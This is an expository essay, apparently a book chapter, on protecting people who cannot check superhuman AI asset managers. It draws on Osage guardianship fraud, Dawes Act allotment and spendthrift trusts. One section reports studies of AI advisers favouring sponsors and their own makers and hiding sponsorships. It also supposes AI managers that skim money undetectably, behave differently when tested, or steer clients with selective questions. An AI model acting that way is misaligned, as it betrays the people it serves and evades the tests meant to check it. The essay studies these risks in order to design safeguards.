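The Osage Nation had settled on land in Oklahoma that was poor for farming but turned out to hold an enormous amount of oil. A 1906 Act of Congress reserved the oil to the tribe and divided the royalties among its members. In 1920, a newspaper calculated that each Osage would receive about $10,000 that year, or $138,000 in 2021 dollars, according to the Library of Congress (2021). By 1923, the wells were netting $27 million a year, according to the Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror*.

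The Osage had a secure legal right to this income, but many could not control it. Federal law treated Osage adults as unable to manage their affairs unless the Interior Department gave them a certificate of competency, and a county court could appoint guardians for those it judged incompetent. In practice, the government deemed Osage people with no white ancestry incompetent, according to Marketplace's *How government-mandated "guardianship" enabled the Osage murders* (2023). Their guardians were non-Native lawyers, businessmen, politicians and ranchers, who could refuse them even a tube of toothpaste.

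Some guardians bought cars and resold them to their wards at five times the price. If a guardian paid $1,000 for a car, the profit would equal a full year's allowance for an Osage adult without a certificate, which Congress set at $1,000 a quarter in 1921. According to Shortform's summary of David Grann's book *Killers of the Flower Moon*, guardians also bought goods from their own shops at inflated prices, took kickbacks from other shops and banks, and lent their wards money at very high interest. The summary includes a government estimate that guardians had swindled the Osage out of $8 million before 1925. That is about 30% of the oil income for 1923, but guardians took it over more than one year.

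Merchants could also claim money from an Osage person's estate. BNN Bloomberg describes a trading company's claim for almost $17,800 against the estate of a woman who died in 1930. Her executor approved it although, according to a letter in the file, the debt was her husband's, and he had died seven years earlier.

In 1924 the Interior Department accused about two dozen guardians of corruption, and all of them settled. Not every accused guardian was guilty. A federal judge found that three brothers accused of defrauding an Osage orphan had used the guardianship to protect his family's land from his stepfather, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by NASGA (2022), a campaign group against guardian abuse.

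Most of these schemes were simple self-dealing, which fiduciary law already forbade. An honest court could have discovered many of them by comparing a guardian's bills with shop prices. The Interior Department tried to restrict how guardians used the money, and refused to pay the guardian of Rosa Lasley, an Osage woman, unless he put her income into government bonds or bank deposits. In *Work v. Lynn* (1924), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the department could not impose this condition, because only the county court could control how he invested the money. The Supreme Court did limit the payments to $1,000 a quarter. The Oklahoma court in *Wright v. Lamb* had earlier refused to apply that limit to county courts, presuming that Congress had "full faith in the integrity of our county courts".

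Evidence from elsewhere in Oklahoma suggests that this faith was misplaced. Gertrude Bonnin, a Sioux writer also known as Zitkala-Sa, investigated guardianships among the Cherokee, Choctaw and three other tribes for a 1924 report. Harris recounts that county judges there faced election every two years and depended on guardians' votes, while shopkeepers depended on guardians to spend wards' money at their shops. Yes! Magazine quotes the report's finding that one lawyer received $35,000 from a ward's estate without ever appearing in court.

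Owners without guardians could also lose their wealth. In 1912 the Oklahoma Supreme Court considered two Choctaw sisters who were about to sell inherited land, reputedly worth about $40,000 because of its asphalt. One had agreed to sell her share for $450. The court ordered the appointment of a guardian because it was certain the sisters would be deceived. It was probably right about the buyers, but guardianship took away the sisters' right to make their own decisions and exposed them to the risk of years of bad management instead of one terrible sale. A rule that only blocked sales made without independent advice would have interfered much less.

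### The murders and the politics behind them

In the same years, some people murdered Osage for their money. A corrupt guardian could profit for as long as the ward lived, whereas the murderers wanted to inherit *headrights*, the shares in the oil income. William Hale, a rancher, planned several of the killings with the help of his nephew Ernest Burkhart, who had married an Osage woman, Mollie. This was expropriation by violence, unlike the guardians' gradual theft, but a guardian could also be involved in the killings. A register in the National Archives lists Burkhart as the guardian of his and Mollie's children.

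Theft and murder became easier because the Osage had so little political power. Congress decided who was competent and who could inherit, and county courts supervised the guardians. In 1921 Congress declared the tribe's members citizens, but the same Act continued to limit what those without certificates of competency could receive. By then tens of thousands of oil workers had moved to the area, so the Osage had little hope of outvoting them. Bunk's *The Missing Politics of Scorsese's 'Killers of the Flower Moon'* argues that the federal presumption of Native incompetence was a primary cause of the losses and murders. Corrupt people still had to choose to steal and kill, but the policy gave them access to Osage wealth and left the victims few ways to stop them.

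The Osage guardians had wide powers and faced little effective review, and their wards could not vote to end the system. The guardians in GAO's cases also had wide powers and little effective review, so neither group needed to be much cleverer than everyone else to take their wards' wealth.

### Limiting what a guardian can take

An Act of Congress in February 1925 gave guardians of Osage people thirty days to file a full account under oath and return whatever they still held of payments above $4,000 a year for each adult. The Interior Department now had to approve new guardians, and both the court and the department's local office had to approve their spending. The Act also stopped anyone convicted of killing an Osage person from inheriting from the victim.

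The limit seems to have worked in at least one case. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Hickey v. United States* (1933), a guardian named Bird had received his ward's quarterly payments in full until September 1924. After the Act he returned the excess, and no later payment exceeded $1,000. At $1,000 a quarter, a ward with a yearly income of $10,000 would have had $6,000 out of the guardian's reach.

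The federal government managed the rest, but dividing control between two managers doesn't help owners much if they can't check either one. The Interior Department's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement* (2011) describes the end of a long lawsuit over how the government had managed and accounted for the tribe's trust assets.

Modern judges can use the same idea by making *limited orders*. For example, a guardian might be allowed to pay bills from one account but not to sell the house or change the investments. This protects the ward's freedom and reduces what a dishonest guardian can steal. But the judge has to predict which decisions the ward will need help with, and may have to hold another hearing if those needs change.

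### Bonds and audits

Bonds can pay even when the thief has spent the money or disappeared, as the secretary in the District of Columbia had. They also give the insurer a good reason to investigate a guardian's finances. Official checks can be very weak. GAO's investigators applied to become certified guardians in four states under two invented identities, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number. They obtained certification or met the requirements in all four, though they had chosen states without fingerprint checks or long training courses.

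The bond has to be large enough to cover what a guardian could steal. The court in Carter's case collected a $20,000 bond, which would have covered only 1% of the $2 million theft in Colorado. A bond pays only after someone discovers and proves the wrongdoing, so it works best alongside independent audits.

Audits are expensive for small estates. A $1,500 annual audit would take 0.15% a year from a ward with $1 million but almost 4% from one with $38,000. Auditing a random tenth of the smaller estates each year would cut their average cost to about 0.4%, but penalties would have to be high enough to deter guardians who expected to escape an audit. It isn't clear which forms of supervision work best. A summary of GAO's work published by NAELA, an association of elder-law attorneys, recommends evaluating the cost and effectiveness of promising monitoring practices.

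### Avoiding guardianship

Supported decision-making lets owners keep making their own decisions, and they can reject a supporter's advice or find another supporter. A ward can't do either with a guardian. But an informal supporter may not have to buy a bond or file accounts, so a disloyal one may face even less scrutiny than a guardian. Someone with advanced dementia may also be unable to make decisions even with good support.

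The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a model law from 2017, combines several of these reforms. It bars courts from appointing a guardian if something less restrictive, such as supported decision-making, would meet the person's needs. It also lets a judge approve a single transaction, such as the sale of a house, without putting the person's other property under someone else's control. This could suit outmatched owners who need protection only for such transactions. But each state chooses whether to adopt the Act, and Harris notes that not all have and that some non-profit groups have objected to it.

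Harris doubts that reform will be enough. She argues that guardianship has for centuries been a way to take wealth and power from people whom the law labels incapable, and asks whether states should abolish it. Her history is good evidence that lawmakers can abuse the label, but weaker evidence for abolition, because someone still has to pay the bills of a person who can't. A relative who does so informally may not have to file an inventory, post a bond or answer to a judge.

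Harris's history shows how hard it can be for wards to change the rules themselves. In 1928, Arizona's highest court kept Native Americans from voting by ruling that a voting restriction on people "under guardianship" covered anyone whom the law deemed incapable of handling their own affairs and placed under another's control. Most wards today have relatives who can vote, but humans would have no such allies if a law declared them all incompetent to manage property among AIs and they also lost their votes. Humans would be much safer in an AI economy if they kept their votes, since they could replace a bad system of guardianship even if they could not follow everything their managers did.

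## Checking an asset manager one cannot follow

A client who can dismiss a manager still needs to know when to do so. The client can compare the account's returns with a *benchmark*, such as a share index, which roughly shows what the money would have earned elsewhere. If the manager takes a little extra each year, the account should fall behind the benchmark. But returns also differ from the benchmark by luck, which can hide a small theft for longer than a human lifetime.

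### Four hundred years of results

Suppose a manager skims a fraction s of the account each year, and returns vary randomly around the benchmark with a standard deviation of σ a year. After T years the average shortfall is about s, and the random error in that average is σ/√T. Dividing the shortfall by the error gives a *t-statistic*, and researchers often treat a value of 2 as fairly good evidence that luck is not the explanation. Reaching 2 takes

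T = (2σ/s)² years

If the manager skims 0.5% a year and annual returns have a standard deviation of 5%, the owner needs (2 × 5/0.5)², or 400, years of returns to distinguish the skim from chance at two standard errors. If the standard deviation is only 1%, the owner needs 16 years.

| Skim per year | Returns vary by 1% | Returns vary by 5% | Returns vary by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16 years | 400 years | 1,600 years |
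| 1% | 4 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| 2% | 1 year | 25 years | 100 years |

Even after that long, the test would catch the manager only about half the time, because luck is as likely to push the result below 2 as above it. Monthly figures don't help much, since twelve of them contain about as much information about the skim as one annual figure. Meanwhile, a skim of 0.5% a year costs the owner 22% of their wealth over fifty years.

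If a hundred clients had the same manager and their luck was independent, they could detect a 0.5% skim in about four years by combining their results, instead of the 400 years one client would need. But an AI manager might well make the same investments for everyone. The clients would then all have the same luck, and combining their results would not help them detect the skim sooner.

A very capable manager could also skim part of what it earned above the benchmark without ever falling behind the benchmark. The owner wouldn't detect this however many years of returns they checked, because they don't know what the manager could have earned.

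### Goods that buyers can't judge afterwards

Economists call something a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether a cheaper repair would have worked. Asset management is similar because the owner sees the returns the manager produced, but not the returns a more loyal manager would have produced.

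Sellers of credence goods can cheat by doing too much or too little. A manager might trade needlessly to earn commissions, or charge for its best model while running a cheaper one. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models a market in which customers can search for another expert at a cost, and finds that overtreatment and undertreatment can occur together. In this model, customers can be worse off when more experts are honest, because customers then accept recommendations more readily, which gives dishonest experts more to gain from cheating. Better diagnostic ability can also make deliberate undertreatment more common. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a reason to keep checking AI managers even if most prove honest.

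### Limiting what the manager can do

One common safeguard is a *custodian*, a separate company that holds the assets and records every trade. The manager can order trades but can't withdraw the money. This makes it much harder for the manager to steal assets or invent them. Bernard Madoff could report fake trades to clients partly because his own firm claimed to hold their investments.

But a custodian doesn't judge whether a trade is wise. If a manager buys assets from a friendly company at 2% above their value, and these purchases come to a quarter of the portfolio each year, the owner loses 0.5% of the portfolio a year even though the custodian's records are accurate.

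A narrow mandate makes losses easier to see. Suppose the owner tells the manager to follow a public share index, and an honest manager's returns stay within about 0.1% of the index's each year. By the formula above, a 0.5% skim would show up in about two months instead of 400 years, and the owner would only need to compare the fund's return with the index's. But the owner gives up any extra return a superhuman manager could have earned. The manager could also keep income that the index doesn't count, such as fees from lending the fund's shares to other investors.

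Owners who want the extra skill could pay the manager a share of their gains. This encourages the manager to try harder, but it can also encourage gambling. Suppose the manager of a $1 million portfolio gets 20% of any gain and bears none of the losses:

| Investment | Average gain before the fee | Average fee | Average left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain gain of 5% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
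| Equal chances of gaining 40% or losing 30% | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

If the manager also had to pay 20% of any loss, its average fee would be $10,000 either way, and it would have no reason to prefer the gamble. But it would need enough money of its own to cover its share of the loss. Sharing gains doesn't stop theft, since a manager who diverts $100 of profit gives up only $20 in fees.

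An independent auditor can learn far more from individual trades than an owner can from annual returns. Suppose the manager overpays by an average of 0.2%, while the prices it pays vary randomly by 1% around the market price. By the same formula, (2 × 1/0.2)² = 100 trades would be enough to raise suspicion. If the manager traded two and a half times the portfolio's value each year, the overpayment would add up to the same skim of 0.5% a year that an owner would need centuries of annual returns to detect.

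Auditing works less well for a mine or a private company, which has no market price for comparison. It may also miss good investments that the manager never offered to the client. Auditors also have interests of their own. *Selling information to competitive firms* (Kastl, Pagnozzi and Piccolo, 2018) models companies that buy information about their own agents from auditors and certifiers. A monopoly provider in this model may sell imprecise information even when greater precision would cost nothing.

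### When a second opinion brings out the truth

Owners could also hire a second AI to criticise the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when this kind of competition works. The experts in their model have a stake in the decision. They can leave facts out but can't lie about them, because the information they provide is verifiable.

A sophisticated owner may need only one such expert. Suppose a manager says that a fund costs "at most 3%". A sceptical owner assumes that it costs the full 3%, so a manager whose fund costs 2% does better to say so. The same reasoning applies at every lower figure. The owner can therefore infer the cost from a vague claim, but only if they know what the manager might be hiding and why.

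An unsophisticated owner lacks this defence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between experts does not generally replace it, but can if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one adviser gains when the owner buys the fund and another gains when the owner doesn't, one of them will want to reveal any fact that matters, so even a naive owner may hear everything they need.

The interests of two rival fund companies are probably not opposed enough for each to be a reliable check on the other. Each would expose the other's fees, but neither would gain by recommending a cheap index fund. An owner also couldn't verify much of an AI's advice at the time it was given, such as a forecast of a mine's output in twenty years. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari note that theory supports consulting several experts even when their information can't be verified, but an owner who can't follow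 the argument may still not know whom to believe.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, are more optimistic. They prove that a person who consults several AIs with different biases can do about as well as with one perfectly loyal AI, under certain conditions. The main one is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the person's own:

person's goals ≈ w₁ × (first AI's goals) + w₂ × (second AI's goals) + … + a constant

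In one example, each medical AI wants patients to get better but also favours one company's drugs. If every relevant drug company has an AI in the market, the biases cancel out.

Averaging the ratings of several biased advisers may not cancel their biases if the best option has no sponsor. Suppose three financial advisers care about their client's return, but each treats its own company's fund as though it earned 1.5 percentage points more than it does. In a simple average, each company's fund gets a bonus of half a point, so the average favours none of the three companies. An index fund that none of them sells gets no bonus, so it looks half a point worse than it is relative to the companies' funds.

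In one of the theorems, a person tries each AI and then chooses the best one. If the AIs' biases roughly cancel out, competition for the person's business pushes the AIs to serve them nearly as well as a loyal AI would. This requires the person to measure how well each AI served them during the trial, which buyers of credence goods can't do.

### Whom AI advisers favour

Several studies have tested whether current AI models put users ahead of sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site, which encouraged but did not require them to favour certain randomly chosen airlines. A customer then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

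| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a related test, a customer asked to book a flight on a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models never gave false details about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

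Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave better, but more capable models weren't reliably more loyal to users. Larger models treated users better than smaller ones in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, and worse in the other four. Telling a model to serve only the customer often helped, but even then the rate at which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight was often above 90%.

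Customers can sometimes protect themselves quite easily. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models, and from 53% to zero among OpenAI's. A table works well for flights because anyone can see that $600 is less than $1,300. But an owner choosing between two investment strategies would have to rely on the adviser for the figures that matter, such as the expected return or the risk of ruin.

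A sponsor may be able to influence an adviser without controlling it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test in which 12 models answered 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models chose a particular drug in 35% of responses, and in 47.6% when they also saw a clearly labelled advertisement for it. An asset manager that reads companies' promotional material might be open to similar influence.

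Models can also favour their own makers. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) had models write software that needed an outside service, such as data storage, which several companies offered. It compared ten models whose makers or partners sold such services with three whose makers did not. On short tasks, six of the ten chose the affiliated company significantly more often than the comparison models did. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it grew to 39.2 points when the model built a whole project by itself. When that model chose Google for the first file, Google supplied an average of about 90% of the services in later, unrelated files.

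Listing the alternatives for the model did not reliably remove the bias. Catal and colleagues do not treat the bias as evidence of intent, and differences in how well the services suited each task may explain some of it. It still matters for asset management, because a manager makes thousands of choices that its client never sees.

An assistant could steer a client by choosing which questions to ask, leaving nothing false or even slanted in its final recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine such assistants. An assistant with a high-yield fund to sell could ask how much income a client wants but not how soon they might need the money back. Its advice would then follow correctly from the client's truthful answers, so an auditor would have to notice the missing question.

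A company's private instructions can create the same conflict. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that an AI that follows its deployer's secret instructions over its user's may breach the legal principle of loyalty. Even where a fiduciary duty applies, nobody can enforce it against such instructions until someone discovers them.

### Advisers with the same blind spots

A second adviser helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two advisers each miss 20% of bad deals and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 4% of bad deals. Two copies of the same model might both miss the full 20%.

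Copies may also judge each other too favourably. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of hospital chatbots on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave chatbots built on GPT an average of 4.77 and those built on Gemini 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbots 4.57 and the Gemini ones 5.12. Across a dozen similar tests, the models' answers favoured the product or person linked to their supposed identity about 66% of the time, and asking them to be neutral made almost no difference.

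These gaps are small and the models are old, but the experiment suggests an easy precaution. Owners could hide from the second adviser which model produced the plan, and perhaps also which model the adviser itself is. GPT-4o's preference for its own name disappeared when it was accessed through a channel that did not identify it as GPT-4o.

Getting a second opinion from a different developer's AI removes some of the overlap. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Gemini 117 real shopping questions. In 77% of comparisons, the two displayed no source website in common, so a second opinion may at least draw on different evidence.

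Models from different developers can share a bias. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose among ten products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Random choice would have picked it about 67 times. Preferring a known name can be sensible when nothing else distinguishes the products. But in investment, the same preference could lead every adviser to recommend the same large fund companies, and an owner might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

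Shared incentives can matter as much as shared training. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, models from five developers steered shoppers towards sponsored books, with no significant differences between them. Two advisers that earn commissions on the same product are likely to agree about it, even if different developers built them.

### A loyal AI for every owner

The most hopeful proposal is to give each human an AI agent that owes them fiduciary duties and is as capable as the AIs it deals with. Supporters offer it as a reply to the prediction that smarter AIs will push humans to the margins, as humans did to chimpanzees. They argue that if chimpanzees had had property rights and fiduciary law, they could have hired humans to invest for them and shared in the growth of an economy they never understood.

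Project Deal supports part of this, since people with stronger agents got better prices without bargaining themselves. An agent as capable as its opponents could also detect hidden charges and refuse bad bets. But however capable the agent was, it would have less information about a mine than the company operating it.

Good agents might also be too expensive for some owners. An agent that costs $10,000 a year would take 0.1% of a $10 million portfolio annually, but 10% of a $100,000 one. A thousand small owners could share the agent for $10 a year each if it could serve them all at once. AI of a given ability may get cheaper, but counterparties will keep buying better systems, so owners will need agents that keep up with them.

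The harder problem is telling whether the agent is loyal. A chimpanzee with a human trustee could not recognise a breach of trust, let alone take it to court. Some people hope that cryptography can replace trust, and developers of the Ethereum blockchain are working on a standard for AI agents, ERC-8004. Cryptographic methods can show that a particular program made a decision and that nobody altered it, but not that the program was loyal to begin with.

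Good behaviour may also reveal little about whether a manager is biased. Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, model an expert who wants a reputation for being both skilled and unbiased. If the expert cares enough about this reputation, they report truthfully, and the client gets good advice for now. But the client learns only how skilled the expert is, because biased and unbiased experts behave alike. An owner could trust an AI with small sums for ten years and learn little about what it would do with a large one.

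A better test is to change who pays the adviser and see whether the advice changes. Testers could describe the same two funds to an adviser many times, choosing at random which fund offers it a commission. If the adviser tends to recommend whichever fund pays, the testers can tell it is biased without knowing which fund is better. Suppose a commission raises the chance of a recommendation from 45% to 55%. About 400 trials, half with the commission on each fund, would produce a t-statistic of 2. Reaching the same t-statistic for the 0.5% skim took 400 years of annual returns, whereas an AI could answer 400 questions in an afternoon.

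A test is informative only if the adviser behaves in it as it does with real clients. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested and reduced pollution only then. Even if nobody is trying to cheat, the version that testers reach may differ from the one that clients use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's public website and to its interface for software developers a fraction of a second apart, and the two shared only 12% of their source websites on average.

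Individual owners can't easily run such tests, but a regulator or consumer group could run them for everyone, using ordinary accounts. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers a right to data. A private AI that manages portfolios is not a search engine, so lawmakers would have to create similar requirements for it.

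## Property that cannot be sold

An *inalienability rule* forbids owners to sell or give away certain property, whereas most of the protections described so far help an owner refuse a bad deal or put somebody else in charge of the decision. If nobody can legally buy a person's land or future income, a superhuman buyer gains much less by knowing more about it or arguing more persuasively. Americans have restricted sales in this way to protect heirs, Native American landowners and people with serious injuries, with mixed results.

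### Property, liability and inalienability

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three ways in which the law can protect something that belongs to a person:

- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the owner accepts.
- Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy it without the owner's agreement, but must pay a price that a court or another public body sets.
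- Under an *inalienability rule*, the owner can't sell it even to a willing buyer, in some or all circumstances.

The same house can fall under all three. Its owner can refuse a neighbour's offer, the government can take it for a road and pay compensation, and a court can cancel a sale that the owner made while drunk.

A property rule relies on the owner to judge the price, and an outmatched owner judges it badly. A liability rule, which lets someone take the property by paying an officially set price, could be worse because the owner also loses the right to refuse. For example, an AI that had found lithium under a farm could take the land at an official valuation that didn't include the lithium.

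Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for banning sales. A sale can harm other people, as when land goes to a polluter. Owners may also want to bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, or others may think they know better than the owner. A ban also redistributes wealth, and Calabresi and Melamed warn that this may be the real motive for a rule that supposedly protects someone. Self-binding is the most attractive reason here, because an owner who expects AIs to become extremely persuasive might sensibly give up the power to sell while they still trust their own judgement.

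The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman made finer distinctions in *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985). A rule can limit who may hold a thing, what they do with it, and whether they may sell it or give it away. Sales and gifts can come under different rules:

| | Gifts allowed | Gifts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales allowed** | Most property | The assets of someone who can't pay their debts |
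| **Sales forbidden** | A kidney | A vote |

If only sales were banned, outmatched owners could still be talked into giving their property away. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased charitable donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Allowing sales and restricting gifts might be safer for an index fund with a public price, although owners would need an exception to help their own children.

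Limits on who may hold property can also keep it within a group. The Native American news outlet ICT describes nations whose local groups could sell land rights to other members but not to outsiders. In the 1830s the Creek and Cherokee passed laws against selling land without permission from their national councils, and executed some leaders who broke these laws. A modern law could let humans sell land only to other humans, but it would have to stop people from secretly buying it for AIs.

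### How a spendthrift trust works

In a *trust*, a *settlor* hands property to a *trustee*, who manages it for a *beneficiary*. In a *spendthrift trust*, the settlor's terms prevent the beneficiary from selling or pledging payments before receiving them, and prevent creditors from seizing them before then. The trustee can still sell the trust's shares or land and buy others.

The leading American case is *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* (1882). A man had left $75,000 in trust to pay his brother, Charles Adams, an income twice a year for life. Adams owed money to a bank, which asked the highest court in Massachusetts to give it the income instead. Chief Justice Morton refused. He accepted that nobody could give property away outright and forbid the new owner to sell it, but here the trustee could sell the trust's assets, and Adams could do what he liked with each payment once he had it. The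 money had belonged to the brother, who could have left Adams nothing, and the bank could have checked the will in the public records before it lent.

English courts had long taken the opposite view and let creditors reach a beneficiary's life income. The legal historian Joshua Getzler finds it paradoxical that republican America ended up with a more dynastic law of property than England.

The Harvard law professor John Chipman Gray attacked the American rule in *Restraints on the Alienation of Property*. He thought adults should pay their debts, and feared that spendthrift trusts would create a privileged class who could gamble and cheat others yet stay rich. In Blackwell's excerpt, he concedes that commercial prosperity is not a community's highest ideal, but worries about where the fashion for "amiable altruistic sentiment" might lead. His complaint about debts still applies. *Spendthrift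 Trusts and Public Policy* notes that a beneficiary can live in high style while creditors get nothing, and that lawyers now routinely include the spendthrift clause.

Gray's objection is stronger when the creditor is a pedestrian whom the beneficiary injured than when it is an AI lender that could have read the trust's terms. American states commonly let some creditors collect from these trusts, such as children and former spouses owed support, and the government when it is owed taxes.

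A ban on sale helps an outmatched owner mainly by limiting how much they can lose through one bad decision. Suppose a $1 million trust pays its beneficiary 4% a year. A swindler who talks the beneficiary out of a full year's payments gets at most $40,000, whereas an owner with full control of the $1 million could lose all of it in an afternoon. The swindler can come back the next year, but the delay gives relatives time to notice.

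Locking up one's own savings is harder. Morton left open whether owners can do it. According to Chest of Books' *The homestead exemption Part 13*, an older legal text, even courts that accepted spendthrift trusts did not let people use them to shield their own property from creditors. The text reports no decision on whether people could stop themselves from selling, but predicts that courts would not allow that either. Some states have since relaxed the rule on creditors by statute. Owners who wanted to stop themselves from selling might still need new legislation.

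### The allotment of Native American land

The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, was a much larger test. Under it, the federal government divided many reservations into plots for individuals and families, usually of 40 to 160 acres. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the government kept legal title to each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time the owner could use the land but not sell it, and any contract to sell it was void.

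In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) describe the Act's supporters as an alliance between reformers who wanted to protect the new owners from land-hungry settlers and local politicians and speculators who wanted the land opened to those settlers.

Native American land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, but restrictions on individual sales could not have prevented most of this loss. About 60 million of the roughly 90 million acres lost were tribal land that tribes gave up or the government bought as "surplus" and opened to settlers and companies. This was largely expropriation, because Congress had changed the law and tribes had little power to refuse. Butler and Gutmann show in *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* that the total had already fallen from 136 million acres to 104 million by 1890,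 when hardly any owner of a plot could sell it.

Owners of individual plots lost another 27 million acres through sales, fraud and unpaid taxes, mostly after Congress had loosened the restrictions. A 1902 act let heirs sell inherited plots, and a single "competent" heir could demand the sale of the whole plot. Acts of 1907 and 1908 allowed further sales. The earliest 25-year terms were not due to end until 1912.

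The Burke Act of 1906 was particularly damaging because it let the Interior Secretary declare an owner competent and issue a *fee patent*, which gave the owner full title, whether or not they wanted it. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, but also had to pay tax on it. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, counts more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. Officials issued about 10,000 patents without the owners' consent.

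In 1907 and 1908 officials approved nearly every application for a patent, then found that 60% of the recipients had lost their land. A commission sent to the Omaha reservation in 1909 gave patents to people who protested against receiving them and to people who could not speak or read English. The Omaha lost 95% of their land.

Some of this was fraud. At the Otoe Agency, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply, vouched for their competence and charged them for the service. But owners could also lose land without anyone deceiving them. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that when she heard about her patent, she knew at once that she would end up mortgaging or selling. She had no money for the tax and owed other debts. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax and then could not keep up with the mortgage payments.

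Owners like Tsomah needed cash, not better information or a cleverer adviser. The patent let them sell their land and also made it taxable, which gave them a reason to sell. Because both changes came together, it is hard to say how much land they would have lost if it had stayed exempt from tax. A trust for people without wages would have to pay out enough for taxes and ordinary living costs, or its beneficiaries would have good reason to want it dissolved.

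Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their patents and would not pay the tax. In 1923 an appeal court largely agreed that their freedom from tax was a property right, which the government could not remove without their consent. Most other owners gained little from the ruling, because Charles Burke, the commissioner of Indian Affairs, treated anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land as having consented. A rule that AIs can't unlock human property without consent would be similarly weak if officials counted a failure to object as consent.

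### What the restrictions cost

In 1934 Congress ended allotment and kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely. Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare these plots with nearby ones whose owners had full title. Officials had chosen which plots to release, which could bias a simple comparison, so they compared plots within small neighbourhoods and also used the original owner's year of birth. People who received their plots as young children were less likely to get full title before the process stopped.

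Full title increased land use by about half a standard deviation. Dippel and colleagues roughly estimate that it raises the value of an acre by $973 to $4,765, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot. One reason is that a lender can't seize and sell land held in trust, so its owners struggle to borrow for a house or a business.

Inheritance can also make land hard to sell. *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (2019) explains that heirs have to agree almost unanimously before they can sell a plot or change its use. If each owner leaves their share to three children, the plot has 81 owners after four generations. Even if each of them is 95% likely to approve a sensible plan, the chance that all 81 do is under 2%, so the plot ends up being of little use to any of them.

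These estimates measure what happened to the land, not to the families who first owned it. Non-Native people now hold much of the land on reservations, and a family that had to sell its plot in 1910 gains nothing from the houses on it today.

A restriction on sales can therefore be expensive and still be worth having. Suppose a plot is worth 100 with full title, and that 60% of owners soon lose theirs and receive a third of its value. The average owner ends up with

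0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 33 = 60

so a ban on sales is better on average if it lowers the value of the plot by less than 40%. In general, if q is the chance of a bad sale and k is the fraction of the value that the owner receives, the ban is worthwhile when it costs less than q(1 − k) of the value. The case for a ban becomes stronger as buyers become more capable, because q rises and k falls.

Restrictions on sale do more harm when they tie owners to one particular asset. If a family had to keep land whose value, including any income they saved, grew 1% a year, they would have 1.6 times their starting wealth after fifty years. An owner who earned 5% a year on other investments but lost 3% of their wealth a year to smarter counterparties and agents would have 2.5 times their starting wealth. Spendthrift trusts avoid this problem because the trustee can change the investments, and can borrow against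 them if the settlor allows it.

Bans also restrict people who would have sold wisely, and they can be insulting. The Dawes Act treated Native owners as incompetent regardless of their abilities. Yet many owners wanted to keep the protection. In 1931 Nez Perce leaders called it one of their "tangible property-rights", for which they had given up land and independence. People may reasonably value a restriction they bargained for, even if they resent one imposed by others.

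### Sales that need a judge's approval

American lawmakers have tried a compromise for *structured settlements*, which pay injured people compensation over many years. Companies offer to buy the future payments for cash. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 49 states require a court to approve such sales.

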